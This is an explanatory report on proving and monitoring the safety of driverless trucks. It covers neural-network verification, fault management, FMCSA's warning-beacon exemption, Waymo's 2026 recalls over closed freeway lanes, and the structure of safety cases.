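Verifying a neural network means proving that its output stays within limits for every input in some range. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a network reads how far the truck is from the centre of its lane, x, and produces a steering correction in degrees:

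y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.75 when x is between 0.4 and 0.6 metres. Over that range, the first term lies between 0 and 0.2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, so y is at most 0.8. This bound is too high to prove the property because the two terms are never at their largest together. If the engineers split the range at 0.5, the same calculation gives at most 0.6 for the lower half and 0.7 for the upper half, which proves the property.

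Each "max" in a network has two possible states, so a network with n of them can have up to 2ⁿ combinations. In 2017, researchers verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each had five inputs and 300 internal units, which allows more than 10⁹⁰ combinations, although good software rules out most of them without checking them individually. A camera image supplies millions of inputs. Verification tools have since handled much larger image networks, but mostly for narrow properties, such as that slight changes to the brightness of each pixel in one particular picture don't change the network's answer.

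Formal verification could prove that a neural network still recognises a tyre tread in one photograph when the image is made 1% darker, but it could not prove that the network will recognise a different tread.

A recent compromise is to verify the controller and measure the perception software's errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for a small-scale racing car. The researchers recorded the perception errors in different parts of the track, turned them into error limits, and calculated where the car could go over 50 time steps if the errors stayed within those limits. The limits came from a few hundred runs at most. Separate limits for different parts of the track gave tighter predictions than limits based on elapsed time.

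The limits come from a method called conformal prediction. In its basic version, engineers record 99 errors and sort them from smallest to largest. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th on the list. But for a limit that holds all but one time in a million, they would need about a million recordings, so they would again face the problem of proving that something is rare by observing it.

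### Adding the trailer

Nearly all of this work concerns cars. An exception, cited in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020), is a 2011 study by Gattami and colleagues that used game theory to establish safety for convoys of heavy vehicles. In such games, the other vehicle is an opponent, and a situation counts as safe if the truck can avoid a collision whatever the opponent does.

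Convoys are a convenient case because the vehicles mostly move in a straight line. Three quantities describe a truck following a car: the gap and the two speeds. If a computer divides each into 20 values, it has 8,000 cases to solve. Adding the truck's sideways position, direction and rate of turn, and the trailer's angle and how fast it changes, brings the total to 20⁸, or about 26 billion. Li and colleagues note that such calculations also scale badly with the number of vehicles.

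A simpler model can still give a valid guarantee if it never underestimates the risk. Pek and Althoff represent the BMW's shape with three circles. A truck would need more, and the circles covering the trailer would have to allow for it cutting corners or swinging out. The planner could also limit sideways acceleration to a level at which even a truck with a high load stays upright. However, each simplification rules out some safe manoeuvres, and if too many are ruled out, the truck will keep braking unnecessarily.

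### Which assumptions a truck can check

Each proof depends on a few assumptions. The truck can check some of them while driving:

| Assumption | How it can fail | What the truck can check |
|---|---|---|
| Perception is correct | Software takes a tyre tread for asphalt | Whether the sensors disagree |
| The truck can brake as hard as assumed | Wet road, hot brakes | Brake temperature, wheel slip, deceleration when braking |
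| Others stay within set limits | The car ahead hits something and stops dead | Their measured speed and acceleration |
| The truck responds in time | A computer or message is late | The age of each message |
| The model fits this truck | A different trailer, a load that has shifted | Trailer length, axle weights, how the truck leans |
| The code does what the proof describes | A programming error | Whether each command is one the model allows |

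Response time is the easiest to check. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, studied vehicles that send some of their calculations to outside computers over a wireless link, which makes the response time vary. They put the current response time into the RSS formulas and allowed outside computing only while the traffic situation would still be safe with that delay. In the truck example, one extra second of delay adds 37 metres to the required gap. If the gap were only 80 metres, the truck would have to do the calculation itself.

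Strauss and Mitsch derive their monitors from the proof. At each step, a monitor checks whether the latest measurements and commands are possible in the model. They tested a monitor on a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking would still have prevented the collision. A monitor like this would probably have caught TuSimple's old steering command if the model had limited the age of commands.

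Grip is harder to check because braking gently at 1 m/s² shows only that the road allows at least that much deceleration, not whether it allows 4 m/s². Testing that would require braking at 4 m/s², which is dangerous with a car behind. The road may also be icier 100 metres ahead. Assuming weak braking is safer when in doubt, but lowering the assumed deceleration from 4 to 3 m/s² raises the required gap from 71 to 107 metres.

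The truck can measure how other vehicles move, but it may detect a broken assumption too late. By the time its sensors show that the car ahead has stopped dead, the truck may already be too close to stop. Monitoring other vehicles is still useful when the warning comes earlier, for example when a driver is weaving between lanes.

### Has the risk only moved?

The main objection to formal verification is that its proofs depend on assumptions that may be false. A truck whose planning is proved correct can still crash because its brakes are too hot or its software doesn't detect an obstacle. The word "proved" may also give people more confidence than they should have. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) claims safety only "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors".

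A proof that rests on assumptions still makes the problem much smaller. Instead of 10⁸² traffic situations, engineers have to worry about six or so assumptions, several of which the truck can monitor. They can also concentrate on a much smaller program. Pek and colleagues report that prototypes of their modules have only a few thousand lines of code, so it is realistic to verify the code itself.

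The reply is convincing for planning. No list of cut-ins could cover as many combinations of speed and distance as the RSS proof does, and the proof shows exactly which values matter. The reply is much less convincing for perception, because "Perception is correct" is only one row of the table but covers every kind of object, light and weather that might cause errors in the sensors or the software. Pek and Althoff, for example, assume that the vehicle detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. Verifying that assumption is about as hard as solving the original problem of unlisted failures.

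Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to demonstrate. They argue that with redundant sensing systems, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the perception. If neither of two systems makes a dangerous error in that time, the 3/n rule limits each to about three errors per 100,000 hours, and the chance that both err in the same hour is about one in a billion. This assumes that the systems fail independently, as in the earlier example of three pedestrian sensors, but a camera and a lidar may both miss black rubber on dark asphalt.

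## Stopping safely when something unlisted happens

A driver who hears a loud bang pulls over before finding out what caused it. Developers of driverless trucks hope to deal with unlisted failures in the same way. If the truck can detect that something is wrong and reach a minimal risk condition, nobody needs a complete list of what might go wrong. The argument has four premises:

1. The truck detects the problem.
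2. It detects the problem early enough to act.
3. It can still steer and brake.
4. There is a safe place to stop within reach.

If each premise held in 95% of unlisted events, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 81% of them.

### From a failed check to a stop

Aurora's fault management system constantly checks the whole truck for the conditions that normal driving requires. When a check fails, the software rates how serious the problem is and starts a response that engineers chose in advance, based on that rating and the state of the rest of the truck. It can also stop anyone from engaging the automated driving system, a safeguard that could have prevented the TuSimple crash.

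A check can detect a problem without identifying its cause. Mud, insects, condensation and a cracked lens all make a camera image less sharp, so one check on sharpness covers all of them, as well as blur from causes no engineer thought of. On Aurora's trucks, nozzles first clean a dirty sensor with compressed air and washer fluid. If that doesn't help enough, the truck slows down or pulls over, depending on how poor the view still is.

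The truck needs working steering and brakes to pull over. Aurora installs backups for both, and for computing, communication and power. It calls the risk of a system and its backup failing together for the same reason "very small" but gives no figure.

A backup can also fail unnoticed, because the truck doesn't use it until the main system fails. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* points out that technicians therefore have to test backups regularly. More frequent tests reduce the time a backup can be broken without anyone knowing. Suppose a backup brake computer fails once in 10,000 hours on average (an invented figure). If technicians test it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 5% of the time. If the truck tests it before every ten-hour trip, the figure falls to 0.05%.

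### Outside the domain or outside the training data

Some monitors check whether the truck is still inside its ODD. This is fairly easy for conditions that a sensor can measure, such as wind, or that a map records, such as the type of road.

Detecting that a neural network's input is unlike its training data, called out-of-distribution detection, is harder than detecting that a truck has left its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to drive in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains why the two problems are separate. Training data may be missing or wrong for part of the ODD, and even with good data, the network may have learned the wrong thing. For example, a truck on an approved Texas highway on a clear night is within its ODD, but its network may never have trained on a strip of black tyre tread. Detectors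 also have to cover how road users interact, since a network may have trained on people and on tyre treads but not on a person dragging a tread off the road.

A typical detector scores each input by how far it lies from the training examples, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar objects but causes more false alarms. Suppose a detector checks the road ten times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks. A truck would then have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, or every 1,800 miles, and the fleet of 200 trucks in the earlier examples would have about 11,000 a year. If each one made a truck stop, the detector might create more danger than it removed.

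Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting until several checks in a row agree, but the truck travels 15 metres during each half-second of waiting. A detection rate measured in a test also may not hold on the highway. A detector that catches 95% of the strange objects in a test set may do much worse with objects that the set's creators didn't think of.

### Drive on, pull over or stop in the lane

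Once the truck has detected a problem, its software has to choose where to stop.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on to an exit | The truck has lost a backup but drives normally | Something else fails on the way |
| Stop on the shoulder | The truck can steer but shouldn't go far | Traffic passes very close to the trailer |
| Stop in the lane | The truck can't steer, or there is no shoulder | Traffic arrives from behind at full speed |

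When a problem arises, Aurora's trucks drive if they can to a "preferred pullover", a place on a frontage road beside the highway chosen to keep the truck away from fast traffic. If the problem clears up on the way, the truck continues its trip.

Driving on is often the safer choice. If the next exit is five miles away, the truck needs almost five minutes to reach it. At the invented failure rate above, a truck's one remaining brake computer would fail during that time in about 1 in 130,000 cases. The risk is higher if both computers share a cause of failure, such as overheating.

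Under Bot Auto's one-minute rule, the truck has to make this choice without human help. The company's founder told Fox News that a truck outside its approved conditions would slow down, create space around itself and reach a controlled safe state, sometimes after driving on briefly to find a better place. At 65 miles per hour, a truck that brakes gently at 1 m/s² needs 29 seconds and 420 metres to stop, so one minute leaves it about 900 metres to look for a place before braking. That is enough to reach a shoulder on most stretches of highway, but often not an exit.

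The rule makes sense because a remote assistant may need many seconds to understand the scene, and the wireless connection may fail. People are more useful once the truck has stopped. Aurora's remote specialists review problems that the truck reports, and they can clear it to continue after a fault has gone away. Remote assistants can also help interpret unusual scenes, such as construction zones. But they rely mostly on the truck to alert them, and a truck that has misclassified a tyre tread as asphalt won't detect a problem to report.

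### Where the premises fail on a highway

On a long bridge, there may be no shoulder for a mile or more. The planner can get this from a map, so a truck with a minor fault can stop before the bridge or wait until it has crossed. If a sudden fault occurs halfway across, the truck can only stop in its lane. Work zones are worse because barriers often block the shoulder and may not be on the map yet. Proofs that a safe stop is always possible don't cover these cases, because they assume the truck has somewhere to stop.

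A blown trailer tyre tests the third premise. Aurora's system is meant to detect the damaged tyre, check the rest of the truck and pull over when it is safe. Most trailer wheels are in pairs, so the neighbouring tyre can usually carry the load for a short distance. But flying rubber could tear the trailer's air line. Air pressure holds the trailer's spring brakes open, so if it drops far enough, the springs apply the brakes and the truck stops more or less where it is. The tractor's backup computers can't do anything about that. The trailer may also belong to a customer and have no tyre sensors.

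The first premise fails when the perception network is confidently wrong. If the network mistakes the tread for asphalt, every health check still passes, because the lens is clean, the computers are running on time and the network's output shows no uncertainty. A second sensor may contradict the network, but this can happen too late to prevent a crash. If the conflict first appears when a stopped car is 100 metres ahead, and the truck starts braking at 4 m/s² half a second later, it still hits the car at about 28 miles per hour.

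The argument's most serious weakness is that engineers still have to show that every dangerous cause disturbs something the truck monitors, even though they no longer have to list every cause. That is also a claim of completeness and, like the assumptions behind formal proofs, it is least convincing for perception. If monitors miss one dangerous error in ten, even a perfect fallback can reduce the danger at most tenfold.

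The argument also covers only one truck at a time, but a single cause can stop many at once. FreightWaves reports that a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025 disrupted more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis. Requests for remote assistance overwhelmed Waymo, and the city's emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's hotline for first responders.

A faulty software update, a mobile network outage or a sudden storm could do the same to trucks. Aurora has also connected its cyberattack detection to the fault management system, which is sensible, but a false alarm that reached every truck could stop the whole fleet. Bot Auto's rule would help the trucks stop without waiting for a person, but it wouldn't get them moving again. If 200 trucks each needed ten minutes from one of ten remote assistants, the last truck would wait more than three hours.

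### The stopped truck as a hazard

A truck stopped on the shoulder is out of the traffic lane but still close to it. The right shoulder of an interstate is usually about 3 metres wide and a trailer is 2.6 metres wide, so there may be less than half a metre between the trailer and the lane. At night, a tired driver may also mistake the trailer's lights for those of a moving truck and steer towards them.

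American truck drivers have to switch on their hazard lights and, within ten minutes of stopping, put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. According to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, one triangle generally goes about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, the farthest at 200 feet. If a bend or the crest of a hill within 500 feet hides the truck, the driver has to place a triangle 100 to 500 feet away in that direction.

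A driverless truck can't put out warning triangles, so Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights mounted on the cab instead. FMCSA refused in December 2024. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after FMCSA gave it a temporary waiver in October 2025. On 7 October 2026, FMCSA granted a five-year exemption, which other companies can use if they notify the agency and meet its conditions.

*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the amber beacons must be visible from the front and rear and start flashing within five minutes of a stop, and that the ordinary hazard lights must stay on. Companies must report within five days any crash involving a truck that is using the beacons or should be, and must also submit a yearly report. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los*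 (2026), the beacons also need a redundant power source, and the exemption excludes hazardous cargo and passengers. FMCSA's earlier *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) allowed ten minutes instead of five, and required the lights to be at least 100 inches above the ground and to flash at a different rate from the hazard lights.

### How good the evidence for beacons is

Two studies from 2022 compared beacons with triangles. Waymo paid for one, in which 48 people drove past a stopped truck on a test track. Aurora ran the other on Interstate 45 and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024), the refusal, found problems in both:

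- On the track, 9 of 12 drivers detected the truck after a curve in daylight when it used beacons, compared with 12 of 12 when it used triangles.
- On the highway, slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road and light.
- The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in the whole highway study.
- Neither study measured how drivers react to a stopped truck with no warning device, so they may have been reacting to the truck itself.

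Even if the type of device made no difference, all three misses on the curve would fall in the beacon group about one time in nine, so the result is weaker evidence against beacons than it looks. But the result is consistent with the geometry. A beacon on the cab is about 18 metres ahead of the trailer's rear, while the farthest triangle on a divided highway is 61 metres behind it. To give the same warning, the beacon has to be visible from about 80 metres farther away, or 2.7 seconds of driving at 65 miles per hour. A bright flashing light can easily make up that difference on a straight road at night, but it may not around a bend lined with trees.

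Aurora resubmitted the same two studies in 2026, along with its record under the waiver. According to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026), 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles in three months. The beacons had flashed for nearly ten hours in total, with no malfunctions and no crashes while a truck was stopped with them flashing.

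Ten hours is very little evidence. If 1,000 vehicles an hour passed the stopped trucks (an invented figure), about 10,000 drivers saw the beacons. By the 3/n rule, zero crashes would show only that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 passing vehicles crashes, and a rate near that would be alarming. Aurora's driverless total was also only about 250,000 miles in January 2026, so at least half of the miles under the waiver must have been supervised by a trained person who could have taken over and chosen where to stop.

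FMCSA nevertheless concluded that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as triangles. Infobae reports that the agency found that drivers braked or changed lanes farther from the truck when they saw beacons, and that it found no evidence that triangles substantially improve reaction times. Beacons can also start flashing at once, the wind can't blow them over, and nobody has to walk along a dark highway to set them up.

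### The objections

FMCSA received 402 comments on the 2026 application. The American Trucking Associations and Waymo supported it. Two road-safety groups opposed it, as did the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles. In Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), OOIDA objects that the studies covered too few kinds of road, weather and light, and that beacons can't meet the rule for curves and crests.

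OOIDA also asked what happens if the truck is lying on its side or the beacons fail. FMCSA replied that triangles can fall over too, that an injured driver may be unable to place them, and that it had no data showing that beacons fail more often. The comparison is fair, but the reply is weak because the law requires the agency to find that an exemption is likely to be at least as safe as the rule it replaces, and a lack of data on failures doesn't help show that.

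OOIDA's point about curves is the most convincing, but developers could partly address it. A truck with a detailed map could avoid stopping just beyond a bend or crest whenever it can still drive. The exemption would be easier to defend if it required this.

The Truck Safety Coalition called granting the exemption "regulatory malpractice", according to Land Line. FreightWaves' *Safety groups oppose roadside warning exemption for driverless trucks* reported that the group had already complained about the first application because it didn't include how often trucks had needed warning devices. Under the 2025 waiver, companies had to tell FMCSA how often the beacons came on, for how long, on what kind of road and why, but they could ask the agency to keep those details confidential. Publishing them would help outsiders judge how often a driverless truck has to stop beside fast traffic because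 it can't reach anywhere better.

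## Failures found after deployment: freeway construction zones

Field monitoring means collecting evidence of missed failures after driverless vehicles enter service, and acting on it. In one well-documented case, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026. Robotaxis are cars and often carry passengers, but they have to deal with the same cones, closed ramps and police cars as driverless trucks.

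### How field monitoring works

Monitoring has five steps:

1. Detect the event. The vehicle records things like hard braking, faults and calls to remote assistants. Passengers, police and other drivers report some of what those records miss.
2. Review it. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive, and a Safety Board decides whether to recall them.
3. Find the cause, for instance by replaying the sensor recordings through the software.
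4. Fix it, by changing the software or by keeping vehicles away from the conditions that caused the failure.
5. Watch for recurrence.

Unlike a hazard analysis, monitoring can reveal a failure that nobody imagined, but only after it has happened on the road. Monitoring can also miss failures. If a truck misclassifies a strip of tyre tread as asphalt, it will drive over the tread without braking, and its log may show only a jolt. There is also usually no passenger in a driverless truck to report the failure.

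Watching for recurrence can take a long time. Suppose a fleet enters a closed lane once every 100,000 freeway miles, an invented rate. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would have to drive 300,000 miles after a fix without another entry to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all, and three million miles to show that it has fallen tenfold.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo began offering riders freeway trips in November 2025 in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Employees and their guests had already taken freeway trips for more than a year, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). Waymo had also staged rare events on test tracks and trained its software on thousands of synthetic scenarios.

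NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the defect notice that Waymo filed with the regulator, describes what happened next. On 11 April, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone that had been on the road authorities' schedule. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

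On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones beside their lane and into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, that police chased it, and that it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and the Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June.

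The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owns them all, so it could carry out the recall by updating their software, which it did between 16 and 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that has entered a zone.

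Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, give the date as 29 July. The dates probably refer to different stages, with cars driving without public riders from June and paying customers returning in July, first in Phoenix. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said the service would include areas with construction.

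### Eleven more in the autumn

The cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them, and tried to pass. Video footage described in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) shows the car driving briefly onto the shoulder and an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

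*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo made a change on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The same day, Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at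 the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy at the end of November. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then had its view of the officer briefly blocked, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had already finished the software update for this second recall on 6 November.

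### Why a closed lane can look safe

In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributed the spring entries to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. The first failure mode is a planning error and the second a perception error, but they lead to the same hazard. Both belong under ISO 21448 because either can occur without anything breaking.

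A planning error can send a truck into a closed lane even when the perception software has identified every cone. Many planners add up penalties for each possible path and choose the path with the lowest total. In a made-up example, if staying behind a car that brakes sharply adds 10 points and crossing a line of cones adds 6, the planner will cross the cones. A closed lane is often empty, so a planner that mainly penalizes closeness to other vehicles will favor it.

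Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 20 would stop this, but the car might then hit the vehicle ahead even when an empty lane is available. Crossing the cones is sometimes right, for example when a police officer waves traffic through. Engineers have to compare the two hazards in each situation, and a list that puts "construction zone" and "vehicle ahead brakes" on separate lines doesn't help them do that.

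Waymo didn't name the other hazards. Koopman, the safety researcher, suggests in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that a car might have been driving around backed-up traffic. If so, the software crossed the cones to avoid a delay, which would be a worse mistake than crossing them to avoid a crash.

### What listing construction zones had achieved

Waymo knew about this hazard before it carried public riders on freeways. At the launch in November 2025, its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, said that construction and law enforcement activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Twelve months later, Waymo was banned from freeways because of construction and law enforcement activity.

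Listing the hazard was still useful because it gave Waymo something to test, and its cars probably drove past many construction zones correctly. But the category was too broad to show what the tests had missed, since it includes a closed ramp with a sign, a lane blocked by cones, and a closure that workers are still setting up.

Combinations of situations are harder still. The Japanese catalogue has 40 traffic situations for a highway without intersections, which make 780 different pairs. If Waymo's explanation is right, some of the cars failed because they had to respond to a construction zone and another hazard at the same time.

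The traffic break exposes a different gap, which is that neither a catalogue based on positions and movements nor a proof of safe following distance represents what a movement means. The officer weaving across the lanes was giving an instruction, and the mistake was to treat the patrol car as an obstacle. The catalogue would describe the patrol car as a slow vehicle that sometimes cuts in, so a car that overtook it without touching anything would pass the test. The same manoeuvre would also satisfy the proof.

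### Why the fixes did not hold

The April fix was poorly suited to the May failures. In April, the cars had missed signs on closed ramps leading to planned closures, which a developer can map. In May, cars already on the freeway drove into construction zones from the next lane, so a better response to closed ramps would not have stopped them.

The June update was broader, but Waymo described its improved response to emergency vehicles as applying "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". The traffic break on Interstate 280 was not a construction zone, so that improvement may not have applied there. The reduction in speed could also fail if the software doesn't recognise a construction zone.

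Whether the June fix "failed" depends partly on how narrowly a failure mode is defined. If entering a closed lane is one failure mode, it recurred after each of Waymo's three fixes. If failures involving ramp signs, cones and police count as separate modes, some of the fixes may have worked but left the other modes unfixed. The distinction helps engineers look for the cause, but it makes no difference to people working in the closed lane.

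Two months without entries would not have been enough to confirm the fix. In the six months between the launch and 18 May, Waymo listed entries on three days, or roughly one day every two months. At that rate, there was more than a one in three chance that August and September, the two months before the autumn count starts on 1 October, would be free of entries even if the update had changed nothing. This figure is rough because the fleet was growing and Waymo gave no freeway mileage.

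Koopman argues that temporary restrictions are hard to make work because a company has to track every hazard as it changes. The next entries came three days after the change of 6 November, which supports his argument. A map can keep a vehicle out of closed lanes only if somebody knows about every closure that night, including those that started early or moved. A truck company has an easier job because it can check a few fixed routes every evening, but six cars drove into the Phoenix closures even though those were planned in advance.

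### Floodwater and school buses

Waymo had the same trouble with flooded roads, although the cause was different. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that the water washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio.

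The perception software worked correctly, but the car responded wrongly. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but a car that cannot tell how deep the water is has to stop before reaching it. The Japanese catalogue leaves out flooding because the authorities are supposed to close flooded roads, but this car was able to reach one.

That same day, Waymo restricted driving in places and weather with a higher risk of flooding. It also recalled 3,791 vehicles. About two weeks after the recall, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). Aurora's first driverless truck route runs between two of those cities, Houston and Dallas. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

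In the third case, Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the lights were off, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The collision that followed an officer's hand signals looks similar, since that car also stopped responding to an instruction that still applied. Analysts using STPA look for this kind of failure by asking whether a command can be cut short.

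| Failure | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Entering closed freeway lanes | April: restrictions and better awareness of closures | Seven entries on 18 May |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | June: software update | Eight entries from 1 October to 6 November |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 6 November: less exposure to closed lanes | Three entries on 9 November |
| Driving into floodwater | 20 April: limits by weather and location | More cars in flooded areas in May |
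| Passing stopped school buses | Late 2025: software update | Most of the violations now under federal review |

In June, before the autumn entries, Koopman called the first construction fix Waymo's third failed quick fix. He again asks whether training the software as a single network is to blame, but the recall reports don't contain enough information to answer that.

### Phantom braking in trucks

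There is much less public evidence about trucks. OECD's *AI-Driven Autonomous Trucks Tested on U.S. Highways Raise Safety Concerns*, a machine-written summary of press coverage, mentions phantom braking (braking for something that isn't there), pauses in testing and the return of human operators, but reports no harm. It doesn't say how often any truck braked falsely, so it is only weak evidence of phantom braking.

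Phantom braking should be easier to monitor than entries into closed lanes. The truck logs every instance of hard braking, and a reviewer can check whether anything was in the road. Most false braking also hurts nobody, so a developer can collect many examples before one causes a crash. A failure to recognise a closure creates no such log entry, and the first known case may be a fatal crash.

Fixing one of these problems can make the other worse. If a truck slows sharply whenever it might be in a construction zone, it will also slow for cones that workers have left on the shoulder. A developer therefore has to monitor for both problems after fixing either one.

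### Who pays for the discovery

Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", with some justification. It found the entries, reported them to the regulator and updated thousands of cars in about two weeks. No company could retrain thousands of human drivers that fast. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn entries, and SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) noted in July that the freeway problems had not killed or injured anyone so far.

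The lack of injuries in the 24 entries is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, it is consistent with an injury rate as high as one in eight entries. The entries also came in clusters, so they amount to fewer than 24 independent observations. A loaded truck weighs perhaps fifteen times as much as one of these cars and needs far more room to stop once it is behind the cones.

Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem. At the time of the recall, the Arizona Daily Star found four incidents on or near Phoenix freeways in the federal data. None was in a construction zone, although six cars had already driven into one. The newspaper also reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety put the crash rate of Waymo's cars in Phoenix 76% below that of human drivers. A fleet can have few crashes overall and still have a serious failure mode that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

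The risk fell on passengers like Slade, the road workers and the officer who drove in front of a moving car to slow it down. The passengers had at least chosen to get in. Koopman argues that a company putting safety first would have started investigating on 11 April, after the first entry, instead of waiting for more. He notes that all three recalls followed prominent news stories, though he grants that this doesn't prove the stories caused them.

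The flood case suggests he is right about the delay. Waymo's Safety Board decided on that recall four days after a single event, whereas the construction recall took 58 days and 13 entries. One difference is that the flood swept a car away, while the cars in the construction zones drove out again. A better rule would be to judge an event by what could have happened. The freeway service should stop the first time a car drives at speed where people are on foot.

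Supervised testing would expose the public to less risk, but it is slow. If 3,871 cars produced 13 entries in six months, a test fleet of 100 cars doing the same kind of driving would produce about one every year and a half. That is probably why Waymo's own trips before the launch had not revealed the problem. When failures are this rare, it is hard to avoid discovering some of them on public roads. This excuses the first entries in Phoenix but not the autumn ones. By then Waymo knew what to look for and could have staged closures on a track, or kept specialists at the wheel near construction until it had shown that the fix worked.

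## Safety cases and regulatory approval

Before a truck runs without a driver, someone has to decide whether the hazard analyses, test results, mileage and fallback plans are together enough, though each is incomplete in its own way. Developers organise this decision with a safety case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. Beuse and Lieu (2023) call evidence without a claim "simply trivia" in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, which describes Aurora's approach.

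The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the hardest part of a safety case to check. To use its 4.5 million passed tests as evidence that its trucks are acceptably safe, Aurora has to explain why those tests represent what the trucks will meet on the road.

### From a claim down to a test result

Here is one branch of a safety case for a truck about to drive from Dallas to Houston at night. The top two claims are close to Aurora's published wording, and the rest is invented.

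| Level | Claim | What has to be true for the claim to hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The truck is acceptably safe on this route at night | It is safe in normal driving, safe when something breaks, and so on |
| 2 | It is acceptably safe in normal driving | It avoids every hazard on the list, and the list is complete enough |
| 3 | It does not hold its speed towards an object it should avoid | It handles every kind of object on the list, and the list is complete enough |
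| 4 | It stops for a strip of tyre tread on a dark road | It detects the tread in time and brakes in time |
| 5 | It detects a tread 8 centimetres high from 230 metres away | It detected the tread in all 600 night-time approaches on a track |

By the 3/n rule, 600 approaches without a miss suggest that the truck misses fewer than 1 tread in 200, provided the track resembles the highway. A loaded truck can just stop within the 230 metres on a slippery road. But the tread beyond the crest in the earlier example only comes into view at about 200 metres. Level 4 therefore needs another claim, that the truck slows down before such crests. Writing out the argument exposes this gap, which the test result alone would not.

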